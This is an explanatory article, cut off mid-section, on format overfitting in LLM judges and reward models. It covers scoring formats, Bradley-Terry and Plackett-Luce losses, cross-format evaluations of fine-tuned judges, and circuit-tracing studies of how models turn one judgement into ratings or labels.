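# Format overfitting in reward and judge models

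## Judge models and the formats in which they compare answers

Format overfitting is a possible flaw in AI systems that grade the answers of other AI systems. Developers usually train such a grader on examples in one format, most often a question with two answers and a label showing which is better. The grader has overfitted to that format if it does well in it but cannot apply the same standard of quality in another, such as when asked to score an answer out of ten or pick the best of five. Researchers disagree about how common this is and what goes wrong inside the model when it happens.

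A *judge model* is a language model used to evaluate answers. A *fine-tuned judge* has had further training for that task. Other judges are general-purpose models given written instructions.

Judge models are most visibly used to rank systems. In a benchmark, several systems answer the same questions, a judge compares the answers, and the wins are added up to make a leaderboard. In *PRIMEAPE*, a test of judges in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that leaderboards, data collection and preference learning now all use judge verdicts. Judges also select among several answers from a single system. In the version described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model writes N complete answers to a question, and the judge scores each one separately with a whole number from 0 to 100. The answer with the highest score is selected, or the first of them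 if there is a tie.

Judge models have the widest effect when they are used in training, because another model can learn their mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the people whose preferences it learned from.

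### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A *scalar reward model* reads one prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, with no explanation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small layer added to a language model turns the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into the score.

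A *generative judge* writes its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. A widely copied prompt for such judges comes from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Its instructions are to compare two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, explain the comparison briefly, and disregard the answers' order and length. The reply must end with the letter A, B or C in double square brackets, where C means a tie.

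A scalar reward model can only score one answer at a time. To compare two answers, one runs it on each and checks which score is higher, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result. Depending on the prompt, the same generative judge can grade one answer, choose between two or rank ten, and its design does not guarantee that those verdicts will agree.

Scalar and generative judges also differ in whether repeated runs help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out that a scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. Their generative judge produces different critiques on different runs, with scores from 1 to 10, and they add up the scores from many runs to get a finer-grained result.

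### The formats, on one example

A *format* fixes how many answers the judge sees at once and what kind of verdict it must return. Take the prompt "Why does pasta take longer to cook on a high mountain?" and three answers:

- **A:** "Air pressure is lower up there, so water boils below 100 °C and the pasta sits in cooler water."
- **B:** "Because water boils at a lower temperature."
- **C:** "Mountain air is far colder than air at sea level and constantly draws heat out of the pot. The water therefore needs much longer to reach the 100 °C that pasta requires, and the cooking time rises accordingly."

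The *criterion* is the standard of quality that the training labels should reflect. Here, the explanation must be correct and complete. A meets this criterion. B is correct but leaves out the cause. C is wrong, although it is the longest and sounds the most thorough.

In *pointwise scoring*, the judge gives each answer an absolute score or grade without seeing the others. For example, answers A, B and C might get 5, 3 and 1 out of five.

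In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers together and chooses the better one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) distinguish two versions of this format in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The judge either scores both answers in one reply or only names the winner. Liu and colleagues note that a judge that can only compare answers can hardly rate an answer presented alone.

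In *K-way judging*, also called listwise judging, the judge sees K answers and either picks the best or ranks them all. *MR. Judge* (2025), whose judge handles images as well as text, frames this as a multiple-choice question. Each answer gets a letter, and the judge reasons about the answers before naming one letter. For the pasta question, the right pick is A and the right ranking is A, B, C.

*Multi-label judging* asks for several labels at once. The judge may have to mark every acceptable answer, which here means A and B. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) allows for this by describing verdicts that name one or more best candidates. Or the judge may give a verdict on each of several qualities. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) split an instruction into its separate requirements and ask for "yes", "partial" or "no" on each. One instruction calls for two sentences,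 no letter "e", and correct grammar. The sample answer has two grammatical sentences but several e's, so the correct labels are yes, no, yes. On the pasta question, answer B might earn a "yes" for correctness and a "partial" for completeness.

An evaluation can also combine formats. Mikhailov and colleagues show their judges two answers and ask them to pick a winner or declare a tie on each of five qualities, including relevance and safety.

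People often choose a format based on cost, but the cheaper format for training a judge can differ from the cheaper one for using it. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *IRPM* that pairwise preferences are cheaper to collect at scale than absolute scores, which favours pairs for training. When the judge is then used to reward another model, comparing every pair takes 3 calls for three answers but 120 for sixteen, where pointwise scoring needs 16. Showing the judge the whole list at once avoids the extra calls, but an answer's score can then depend on the other answers in the list. People therefore have a standing incentive to train a judge in one format and use it in another.

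### From scores to probabilities

The standard link between scores and pairwise choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and treats choices as noisy reflections of the scores. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training a scalar reward model on pairs means making the labelled choices as probable as possible under this formula. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

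$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and A beats C with probability σ(2), or 0.88. If A is labeled better than B, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the model had swapped their scores, the loss would have been 1.31. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores and doesn't determine their absolute level.

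For more than two answers the usual extension is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses for learning rewards from rankings. It builds a ranking one place at a time. The best answer comes out of the full set, the second best out of what remains, and so on. Writing *r*₍ₖ₎ for the score of the answer in place *k*, the probability of a whole ranking is

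$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

The first factor is the probability that A is picked first, e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The second is the probability that B is picked over C, which is again 0.73. Multiplying them gives the full ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

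A judge with these scores would choose A in 73% of contests with B alone and in 67% of three-way contests. Its scores for A and B are the same in both formats, and the rate falls only because C takes a small share of the picks. Raw success rates in different formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a modest drop from two answers to three is not evidence of overfitting.

Generative judges learn from a different loss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, write it as

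$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(l \mid s)$$

where *s* is the text containing the instruction, the prompt and both answers, *l* is the correct label, "A" or "B", and π is the probability the model gives to that label as its next token. There is no score *r* anywhere in this expression. Training raises the probability of a letter after a certain kind of text, and whatever the model learns about the quality of a single answer, it learns on the side. That is how format overfitting could arise in the first place.

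A pairwise generative judge is awkward to use as a source of rewards because it picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the model learns to write more answers like A and fewer like C. The usual way to get rewards from a pairwise judge is to have it compare each new answer with a reference answer, then use the probability it assigns to the new answer's letter as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a generative judge and a model that outputs scores on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative judge was clearly better at ranking pairs, but most of its lead disappeared when the two supplied rewards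 for training. They call the experiment preliminary, but its result matches earlier findings they cite.

### Three ways to fail in a new format

A judge model's accuracy can fall for at least three different reasons when the format changes, and the fall alone doesn't show which is responsible. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, a small fine-tuned judge called Prometheus-2-7B agreed with unanimous human verdicts on 81.6% of MT-Bench pairs when it scored each answer separately. When it had to name the winner directly, without writing out its reasoning first, agreement was 33.4%, well below chance. With reasoning first, agreement rose to 75.4%. Perhaps the model could not tell which answer was better when it saw both, or perhaps it could but had trouble with the question or with the form of the reply.

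**Producing a valid verdict.** A judge asked to grade an answer out of five might write a paragraph of praise and no number. Mikhailov and colleagues measured this separately for twelve judges released in 2024 and 2025. Only 76.9% of the outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more forgiving program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts it was meant to extract. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judge verdicts vary between runs, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, while another judge had almost no unreadable verdicts. The paper attributes this to a bug in generation. Once the software forced every reply into a fixed structure, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) kept only models that returned a readable data structure in at least 90% of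 replies, whether or not the verdict was correct, which reduced the number of models from 37 to 30.

Unreadable verdicts are the easiest failure to fix, and they are easy to mistake for bad judgement. Mikhailov and colleagues count them as errors, as many benchmarks do. When they asked for written reasons along with the verdicts on all five qualities, their three least compliant judges gained 7.0 points on the main accuracy measure. The share of valid verdicts from those judges also rose by 10.9 percentage points, so much of the gain may have come from more readable verdicts rather than better judgement. Song and colleagues score format and preference separately during training, and subtract half a point for a badly formed output.

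A judge given a new instruction can return a readable verdict that still answers the old question. For example, a judge asked only whether answer B is complete might still name the best answer overall. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of judges ignoring a new instruction in JudgeLM and PandaLM, two early fine-tuned judges with 7 billion parameters each. They rewrote the prompts so that the judges would reason before giving a verdict, but both kept to the output format from their training and wrote no reasoning.

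**Applying the criterion.** Here the verdict is valid and addresses the right question, but it rests on something other than the criterion. A judge that picks C over B because C is longer has failed in this way. Reaching verdicts through surface cues such as length, style or position is called *shallow judging*. Good form offers no protection against errors of judgement. In the tests of Mikhailov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a valid verdict every time and matched the human label in 68.8% of cases, the best result of the twelve. (One person labelled each pair and a second check followed, so some of the remaining 31% is probably reasonable disagreement.)

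Only this last failure bears directly on whether a judge has learned the standard behind its labels. The central question is why a judge trained in one format does worse in another even when its verdicts are readable and it follows instructions. Either it learned the standard but cannot apply it in the new format, or it never learned the standard and relied on something that happened to work in the old one.

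Researchers have offered three explanations for why a judge model's verdicts depend on format, and all three could be true. Huang and colleagues hold that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task, overfitted to the examples and format of its training. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the internal workings of five models and argue that a single shared judgement passes through fragile output stages specific to each format. They say this is how one model could rate two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity and then answer "No" when asked whether they were similar. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that the format changes which features influence the judge. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone, to the losing answer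 reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% of those based on absolute scores.

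## The view that fine-tuned judges learn only their training format

Huang and colleagues see a fine-tuned judge as a "task-specific classifier", which would only sort inputs of one kind into a fixed set of labels. If a pairwise judge can do only this, it may reliably choose pasta answer A over answer C but have no standard for grading A on its own.

The study first appeared in 2024, with a revised version in 2025, and covers four early open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so its evidence is now dated. It is still the most direct evidence for this view because it tested the judges in formats absent from their training.

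### Four judges on one another's tests

JudgeLM gives each of two answers a score out of ten in a single reply. PandaLM names the better of two answers. Prometheus grades one answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Auto-J was trained both to choose between two answers and to grade a single one.

Each judge came with its own test set. Huang and colleagues ran all four judges on all four tests and changed the prompts as little as they could. To have JudgeLM grade a single answer, for example, they deleted the second answer from its usual prompt, added the rubric and asked for one score instead of two.

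The first three tests in the table use pairs, and their figures are the percentage of pairs on which the judge matched the label. The Prometheus test uses single grades, and its figures are correlations with the reference grades, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
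| JudgeLM-7B | Scores for two answers | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Choice between two answers | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Choice between two, or one grade | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | One grade | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | One grade | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | General-purpose model | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
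| GPT-4 | General-purpose model | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

JudgeLM came close to GPT-4 on its own test, but its grades on the Prometheus test had a correlation of only 0.40 with the reference grades. Prometheus reached 0.86 on that test but scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's pairs, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible verdicts (either answer wins, or a tie).

The general-purpose models did not collapse in this way. The revised version of the study adds DeepSeek-V3, an open model, which scored 79.2% on the JudgeLM test and 0.73 on the Prometheus test. So one model can handle both formats, and the failures are specific to the fine-tuned judges.

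All four judges were trained on single exchanges, and they also did poorly on longer conversations. On multi-turn MT-Bench conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

### Signs of a classifier

If these judges are only classifiers, an ordinary classifier should do about as well. Huang and colleagues trained one on each judge's data, starting from DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't write it and is about 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter judges. It scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test and 72.3% on the PandaLM test, where it beat PandaLM itself, and its grades correlated at 0.835 on the Prometheus test. It failed only on the Auto-J test, with 31.7%, where many examples probably exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

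They also trained two versions of Vicuna, the 7-billion-parameter model behind JudgeLM. One wrote its verdict as text, and the other produced it through an added classification layer. The two did about equally well. On the Prometheus test, the grades from both versions and from DeBERTa correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's grades at only about 0.63.

This is good evidence that a judge can do well on an in-domain test without being able to write or follow instructions. It is weaker evidence of what the judges learned, because a small classifier can also learn a real standard of quality, and models trained on the same labels will tend to share the quirks of those labels whatever else they learn.

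Like the two judges that wrote no reasoning when asked for it, Auto-J and Prometheus responded little to changes in their instructions. Huang and colleagues ran both on tests of factual accuracy, toxicity and safety, once with their general prompts and once with prompts that named the quality to judge. The specific prompts lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points in eight of the nine comparisons. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

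The ninth comparison doesn't fit that conclusion. On SALAD-Bench, which here consists of pairs that differ in safety, the safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, a gain that would be unlikely if Auto-J couldn't use instructions.

The results with worked examples are also mixed. When Huang and colleagues added a few to the prompt, JudgeLM fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test. But GPT-4 also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9% on the PandaLM test, so this weakness isn't specific to fine-tuned judges.

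Their finding that reasoning didn't help JudgeLM looks dated. When they retrained it to write its reasoning before its scores, accuracy on its own test went from 82.7% to 82.3%, and to 78.0% when the reasoning in the training data came from OpenAI's o1-preview. Later judges have benefited more from reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges first to imitate reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, and these beat judges without reasoning in both pointwise and pairwise use.

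The fine-tuned judges scored worst on LLMBar, a benchmark with four sets of adversarial pairs. Each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that looks better. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. A score as low as 16.5% means that the judge consistently preferred the wrong answer.

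That is strong evidence of shallow judging, but not of format overfitting. LLMBar uses pairwise comparisons, so JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J failed in a format they were trained on, with their usual prompts. The judge training may not be the main cause. In the first version of the study, Huang and colleagues report that the DeBERTa classifier beat all four judges on every adversarial set. They suggest that training models to write fluent text also makes them favor it. If so, much of the bias predates the judge training.

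### How much of the loss comes from the format

The same table contains the best reason to doubt the classifier view. Huang and colleagues first showed Prometheus both answers and asked for two grades in one reply, which gave the 24.6% accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs. When they had it grade each answer separately, as in its training, and compared the two grades, accuracy rose to 54.2%.

The model, answers and labels were the same both times, so the gain of almost 30 points comes from the format alone. Prometheus had learned something about quality that it could use to compare answers, as long as it saw them one at a time. On the Auto-J test, grading answers separately raised its score from 16.2% to 47.8%, ahead of JudgeLM and PandaLM, even though only those two had been trained on pairs.

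Some of the 24.6% may not reflect judgement. Two grades on a five-point scale often tie, and some replies may have been unreadable. The published scores don't separate these cases from wrong choices.

Even so, 54.2% is 28 points below JudgeLM's score on the same pairs. An unfamiliar format can't explain the remaining gap, since Prometheus was now using its own format. The unfamiliar questions and labels are likelier causes, and perhaps the coarse scale is too.

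Whenever the cross-tests changed a judge's format, they also changed the questions, the answers and often the source of the labels. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, while people labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests. A fall in accuracy could come from any of these changes.

Some comparisons in the table give an idea of how much they matter:

- PandaLM got 66.4% on JudgeLM's pairs, 16 points below JudgeLM. Both judges work on pairs, and PandaLM kept its usual prompt, so most of this gap must have other causes than the format.
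- Auto-J had learned to grade single answers, yet its grades correlated at only 0.61 on the Prometheus test, against 0.86 for Prometheus.
- GPT-4 reached only 0.74 on that test, even though the reference grades came from GPT-4. Some of Prometheus's lead probably comes from knowing the rubrics and grading habits in its training data.

JudgeLM's 0.40 therefore reflects unfamiliar rubrics and labels as well as an unfamiliar format, and the cross-tests don't separate their effects. But JudgeLM lost little when only the data changed, scoring 68.2% on PandaLM's pairs, almost the same as PandaLM.

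Reliability also varies widely within one format. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues measured JudgeLM's certainty in each verdict and subtracted the certainty of the same model before judge training, to pick out the cases closest to what the judge had learned. On the PandaLM test, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half with the highest certainty by this measure, compared with 67.5% of a random half. When they sent the less certain half of several pairwise tests to GPT-4 instead, the average score rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to GPT-4's own 78.9.

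Huang and colleagues also lack a control for their claim that fine-tuned judges lost their ability to generalise. They compare the judges with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other strong models, but never with the same language models before judge training. Vicuna without judge training might also have correlated at 0.40 on the Prometheus test. If so, fine-tuning would have improved judging in one format without reducing it in the other.

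### New answers and new questions in the same format

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept the pairwise format fixed and changed only what the judges read. Their main data are olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. They collected 20 solutions per problem from each of several models, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a model's style. The "weak" pairs came from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and the "strong" pairs from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

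The judges were three language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, trained on verdicts written by GPT-4o. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge imitates correct verdicts; direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones; and a combination of the two. A judge got credit for a pair of solutions only if it chose the right one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

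Judges trained on weak pairs did worse on strong pairs in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The strong pairs are probably just harder to judge, since the same three language models also did worse on them before any judge training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average fall was 3.5 points without training and 3.6 with it. Singh and colleagues instead interpret the fall after training as a failure to generalise to newer models.

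Retraining gives clearer evidence that the answers seen in training matter, because the format and test problems are identical and only the training answers differ. Judges trained on strong pairs beat those trained on weak pairs on the same strong test. The advantage ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and was largest for Ministral-8B with the combined method.

Scores fell most on new problems. The 24-billion-parameter judge, trained on strong pairs with the combined method, scored 81.3% on fresh solutions to problems from its training and 71.1% on problems it had never seen. Before judge training, the same model scored 37.7% and 38.0% on the two sets, so they were about equally difficult and training created the gap. The judge may have memorised some of the final answers.

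That judge also learned much that carried over to unseen problems, where its 71.1% is far above 38.0%. Familiarity with particular problems explains only part of its skill.

The effects depend on the subject. When Singh and colleagues repeated the work on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, moving from weak to strong pairs lowered performance by at most 1.8 points.

A test that introduces a new format and new questions together will therefore tend to overstate how much the format hurts performance. It is hard to say how much the cross-tests overstate this. Their largest gaps are several times the size of any that Singh and colleagues found, but the cross-tests also changed the kind of question and the source of the labels, both of which Singh and colleagues held fixed.

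### Newer judges in unfamiliar formats

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer judges in formats missing from their training. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Flex-Judge*. They used only about 1,000 written judgements, covering single grades and pairs, to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models that accept images as well as text. They also tested the models on ranking a batch of answers, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

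They report that this training carried over to ranking better than training on pairwise judgements alone did. That fits the idea that training on a single format produces a narrower judge (see the section below on training on several formats). They also note that Prometheus-Vision, a later 13-billion-parameter judge for images trained only on single grades, couldn't follow instructions to compare or rank answers. Huang and colleagues found the same failure in Prometheus.

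Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a judge this narrow, though. Ko and colleagues used no images in their training examples, but when one of their judges graded answers about images, its average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.17 to 0.33. The amount of training seems to matter. With more text examples, results on text tests kept improving while results on image tests got worse. The early judges had far more training than this, always on the same template, so some of their narrowness may come from the amount of repetition.

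*Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter judge for answers about charts. Fine-tuning improved its pairwise verdicts on every dataset but mostly failed to improve its absolute scores. Format overfitting could explain this, but the researchers suggest that it may be because the training scores came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reference scores in the test came from other models. The judge's scores did put answers in a similar order to those of larger models, even where the numbers differed. As in the cross-tests, the effect of format is hard to separate from the effect of the label source.

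Other recent work provides little evidence on whether fine-tuned judges learn only their training format. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) adds pairs to the training of a pointwise judge but tests it only on single answers. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) ranks judges by their best result among the formats they support, which is a fair way to choose a judge but leaves out how each judge performs in its weaker formats.

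One result separates the effect of format from the effect of the data. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-5.4's scores out of ten, then trained it on pairs and then ranked lists made from the same scores. Afterwards, the model matched GPT-5.4's score exactly in 27.3% of cases, compared with 38.3% when a final round of training mixed all three formats. Pairwise accuracy hardly differed, at 76.1% without the final round and 77.1% with it. The pattern was similar on a second dataset.

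The questions, answers and source of labels never changed, so unfamiliar data can't explain the weaker scoring. Training in new formats probably damaged a skill the model had already learned, although some of the gain from the final round may come from extra practice. This supports part of Huang and colleagues' claim, that training in one format can make a judge worse in another, but not the idea that the judge learned nothing beyond its format. The model had become worse at choosing the exact number, but it was still about as good as the version with the final round at telling which of two answers GPT-5.4 had scored higher.

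## The view that one judgment is shared and only its expression changes

In the last experiment, further training made a copy of GPT-5.4 worse at giving the exact score, but it could still identify which of two answers had scored higher. That would make sense if judging an answer and stating the verdict were separate steps. On this view, a model forms the same internal assessment of an answer whatever the prompt asks for, and later stages turn it into a grade, a "yes" or a letter. Disagreements between verdicts in different formats would then come from those later stages.

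For the pasta question, the model would judge that answer B is correct but leaves out the cause. It might then give B a 3 out of 5 in one prompt and answer "No" to "Is this a good answer?" in another, based on the same judgment.

### Disagreement between rating scales

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, asked five models to rate the same answers on four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five steps from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open 7-billion-parameter models. They rated harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 examples of each.

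The two numerical scales agreed best with each other. Agreement was lower between the 1–5 scale and the verbal one, and poor between yes/no and the 1–10 scale on all four qualities.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. When Lee and colleagues sampled five ratings with the same prompt and scale, the ratings still varied. For every model except Mistral, they varied more on the verbal and yes/no scales than on the numerical ones.

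A yes/no question also needs a cutoff, which a short prompt may not specify. A model that reliably scores an answer 6 out of 10 could output either "yes" or "no" without inconsistency. Gemma-3-12B rated the two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity and then labeled them not similar. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, both outputs may reflect the same mistaken assessment.

Feldhus and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that relative preferences are often consistent while absolute ratings are not. But Lee and colleagues did not include pairwise comparisons, so their study supports only the claim about absolute ratings.

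### Tracing a rating and a label inside the model

To look for a shared assessment, Feldhus and colleagues traced the internal activity of five open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. They used five tasks:

- whether a sentence is grammatical
- whether one sentence follows from another (entailment)
- how similar two sentences are
- how positive a Yelp review is
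- how helpful a chatbot's answer is, with answers from the benchmark RewardBench

Each task had two prompts, one for a rating from 1 to 5 and one for a label, usually yes or no. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, but here the models received one answer at a time.

The models had to give their verdict immediately, as the next token. That made it possible to calculate an expected rating from the probability of each number:

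$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 4.4.

A language model consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. To find the connections that matter for a rating, Feldhus and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same length and opposite labels, such as a grammatical sentence *a* and an ungrammatical sentence *b*. Apart from a sign correction, the score of a connection from component *S* to component *R* is

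$$\text{score}(S \to R) = (S_a - S_b) \cdot \nabla R$$

The first factor is the difference in the output of *S* between the two inputs. The second is the gradient at *R*, which measures how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change there. A connection scores high if it carries a difference that the rating depends on.

Because these scores are estimates, Feldhus and colleagues checked them. They ran the model on *b*, reset the highest-scoring connections to their values from *a*, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating this closed. For example, if *a* gets 4.4 and *b* gets 1.4, a reset that raises *b* to 4.1 closes 2.7 of the 3.0 points, or 90%.

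In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly the whole gap. For scale, the grammar task on Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections. Gemma-3-12B was the clearest exception, with almost no recovery on RewardBench or Yelp.

They then traced the label prompts in the same way. Each trace produced a circuit, which is the set of connections found for one prompt. They call the parts that appeared in both circuits the "Latent Evaluator" and the remaining parts "Task Formatters". For grammar on Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits had 17 attention heads in total. Three were shared, nine appeared only for ratings and five only for labels. For sentence similarity, ten of 25 heads were shared.

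The best evidence for two stages is where the circuits overlap in the network. The circuits for rating similarity and for labelling it overlap through the middle layers. In the final layers, the circuit for rating similarity has more in common with those for rating grammar or helpfulness than with the one for answering a yes/no question about the same sentences. So the last layers seem to depend more on the form of the reply than on the task.

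But an overlap only shows that the same components take part in both formats. They could still be doing something different in each.

### Disabling the shared part

If the shared part is a judging system, disabling it should destroy judgement and leave other abilities mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues tested the two parts of this prediction differently. To test the effect on judgement, they replaced the activity on the shared connections, one after another, with activity from the opposite input. Judgement eventually collapsed on every rating task in the study.

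To test whether other abilities depend on the shared components, Feldhus and colleagues set the output of those components to zero and gave the models tests of knowledge. As a control, they disabled an equal number of randomly chosen components. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the shared components lowered accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions from 78% to 48%, while the control lowered it to 20%. Accuracy at checking factual claims rose from 81.5% to 84.0% with the shared components disabled, but fell to 48.0% in the control. Two other models showed the same pattern on every test, and Llama-3.1-8B showed it on all but one, so the researchers conclude that the shared components are specialised for judging in these four models. They are not in Gemma-3-12B, where disabling them lowered medical accuracy to 18%, against 56% for the control.

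However, the control is a weak comparison. Removing ten random components from Qwen2.5-7B pushed its accuracy on the medical questions below the 25% expected from guessing, and many other removals would look mild next to that. Disabling the shared part still cut accuracy on abstract algebra from 56% to 25%. Accuracy at completing simple factual statements fell from 44.7% to 4.7%, about as low as with random removal. The shared components in that model are evidently used for much more than judging.

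### Moving a judgement from one format to the other

The most direct test copied activity between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activity while a model gave a good item a high rating. They then gave the same model a label prompt about a bad item, which it would normally label negatively, and overwrote those components' activity with the recorded activity. If the shared components carry the judgement, the label should flip to "Yes" or, in the entailment task, "Entailment".

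The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped. Figures marked with an asterisk rest on 26 items or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
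| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

Qwen2.5-7B's results come close to what the view predicts. At least 99% of its labels flipped on entailment, similarity and RewardBench, which each had at least 84 items, and on grammar, which had only 26. No model answered "5" to a label prompt, so the output stage was still converting its input into the requested form.

The other models mostly don't behave this way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate ranged from 0% to 25%, and its two highest figures come from 2 of 8 items and 2 of 9. Of the 24 figures in the table, 14 are 25% or lower. Eight are 50% or higher, and five of those are for Qwen2.5-7B.

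Even a perfect flip rate shows only that the copied activity was enough to determine the label, not that the model had already reached a judgement at that point. The activity came from a different, better item, and it may have carried only facts about that item, such as that a sentence has no errors, which later layers then used to form the judgement.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stage. They argue that three labels compete in the entailment task, so the transferred judgement is spread among them and none dominates. In the last layers of Gemma-3-27B, the strongest label has only about 2.7 times the weight of the weakest, compared with about 19 times for similarity. For Yelp and RewardBench, they argue that larger models have more selective output stages, which no longer respond to activity from another prompt.

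This explanation fits some of the table. Gemma-3-27B flipped far more often on similarity than on entailment, and the rates for Yelp and RewardBench were lower on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one. But Qwen2.5-7B flipped on entailment despite its three labels, and Gemma-3-27B never flipped on grammar, which has only two. On entailment, Gemma-3-27B gave "Entailment" an average probability of 8.0% both before and after the transfer. If the judgment had been spread over three labels, that probability should have risen.

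The claim about size is also weak for the Gemma models. Their flip rate on Yelp rose slightly with size, from 0.0% to 1.1%. On RewardBench it fell from 7.7% to 5.3%, but there were too few items for the drop to mean much.

### Whether the shared part depends on the format

Feldhus and colleagues consider another explanation, which they reject mainly because of a second kind of experiment, called steering. On this view, the shared components work partly in a format-specific way, so activity recorded during a rating means little during a yes/no question.

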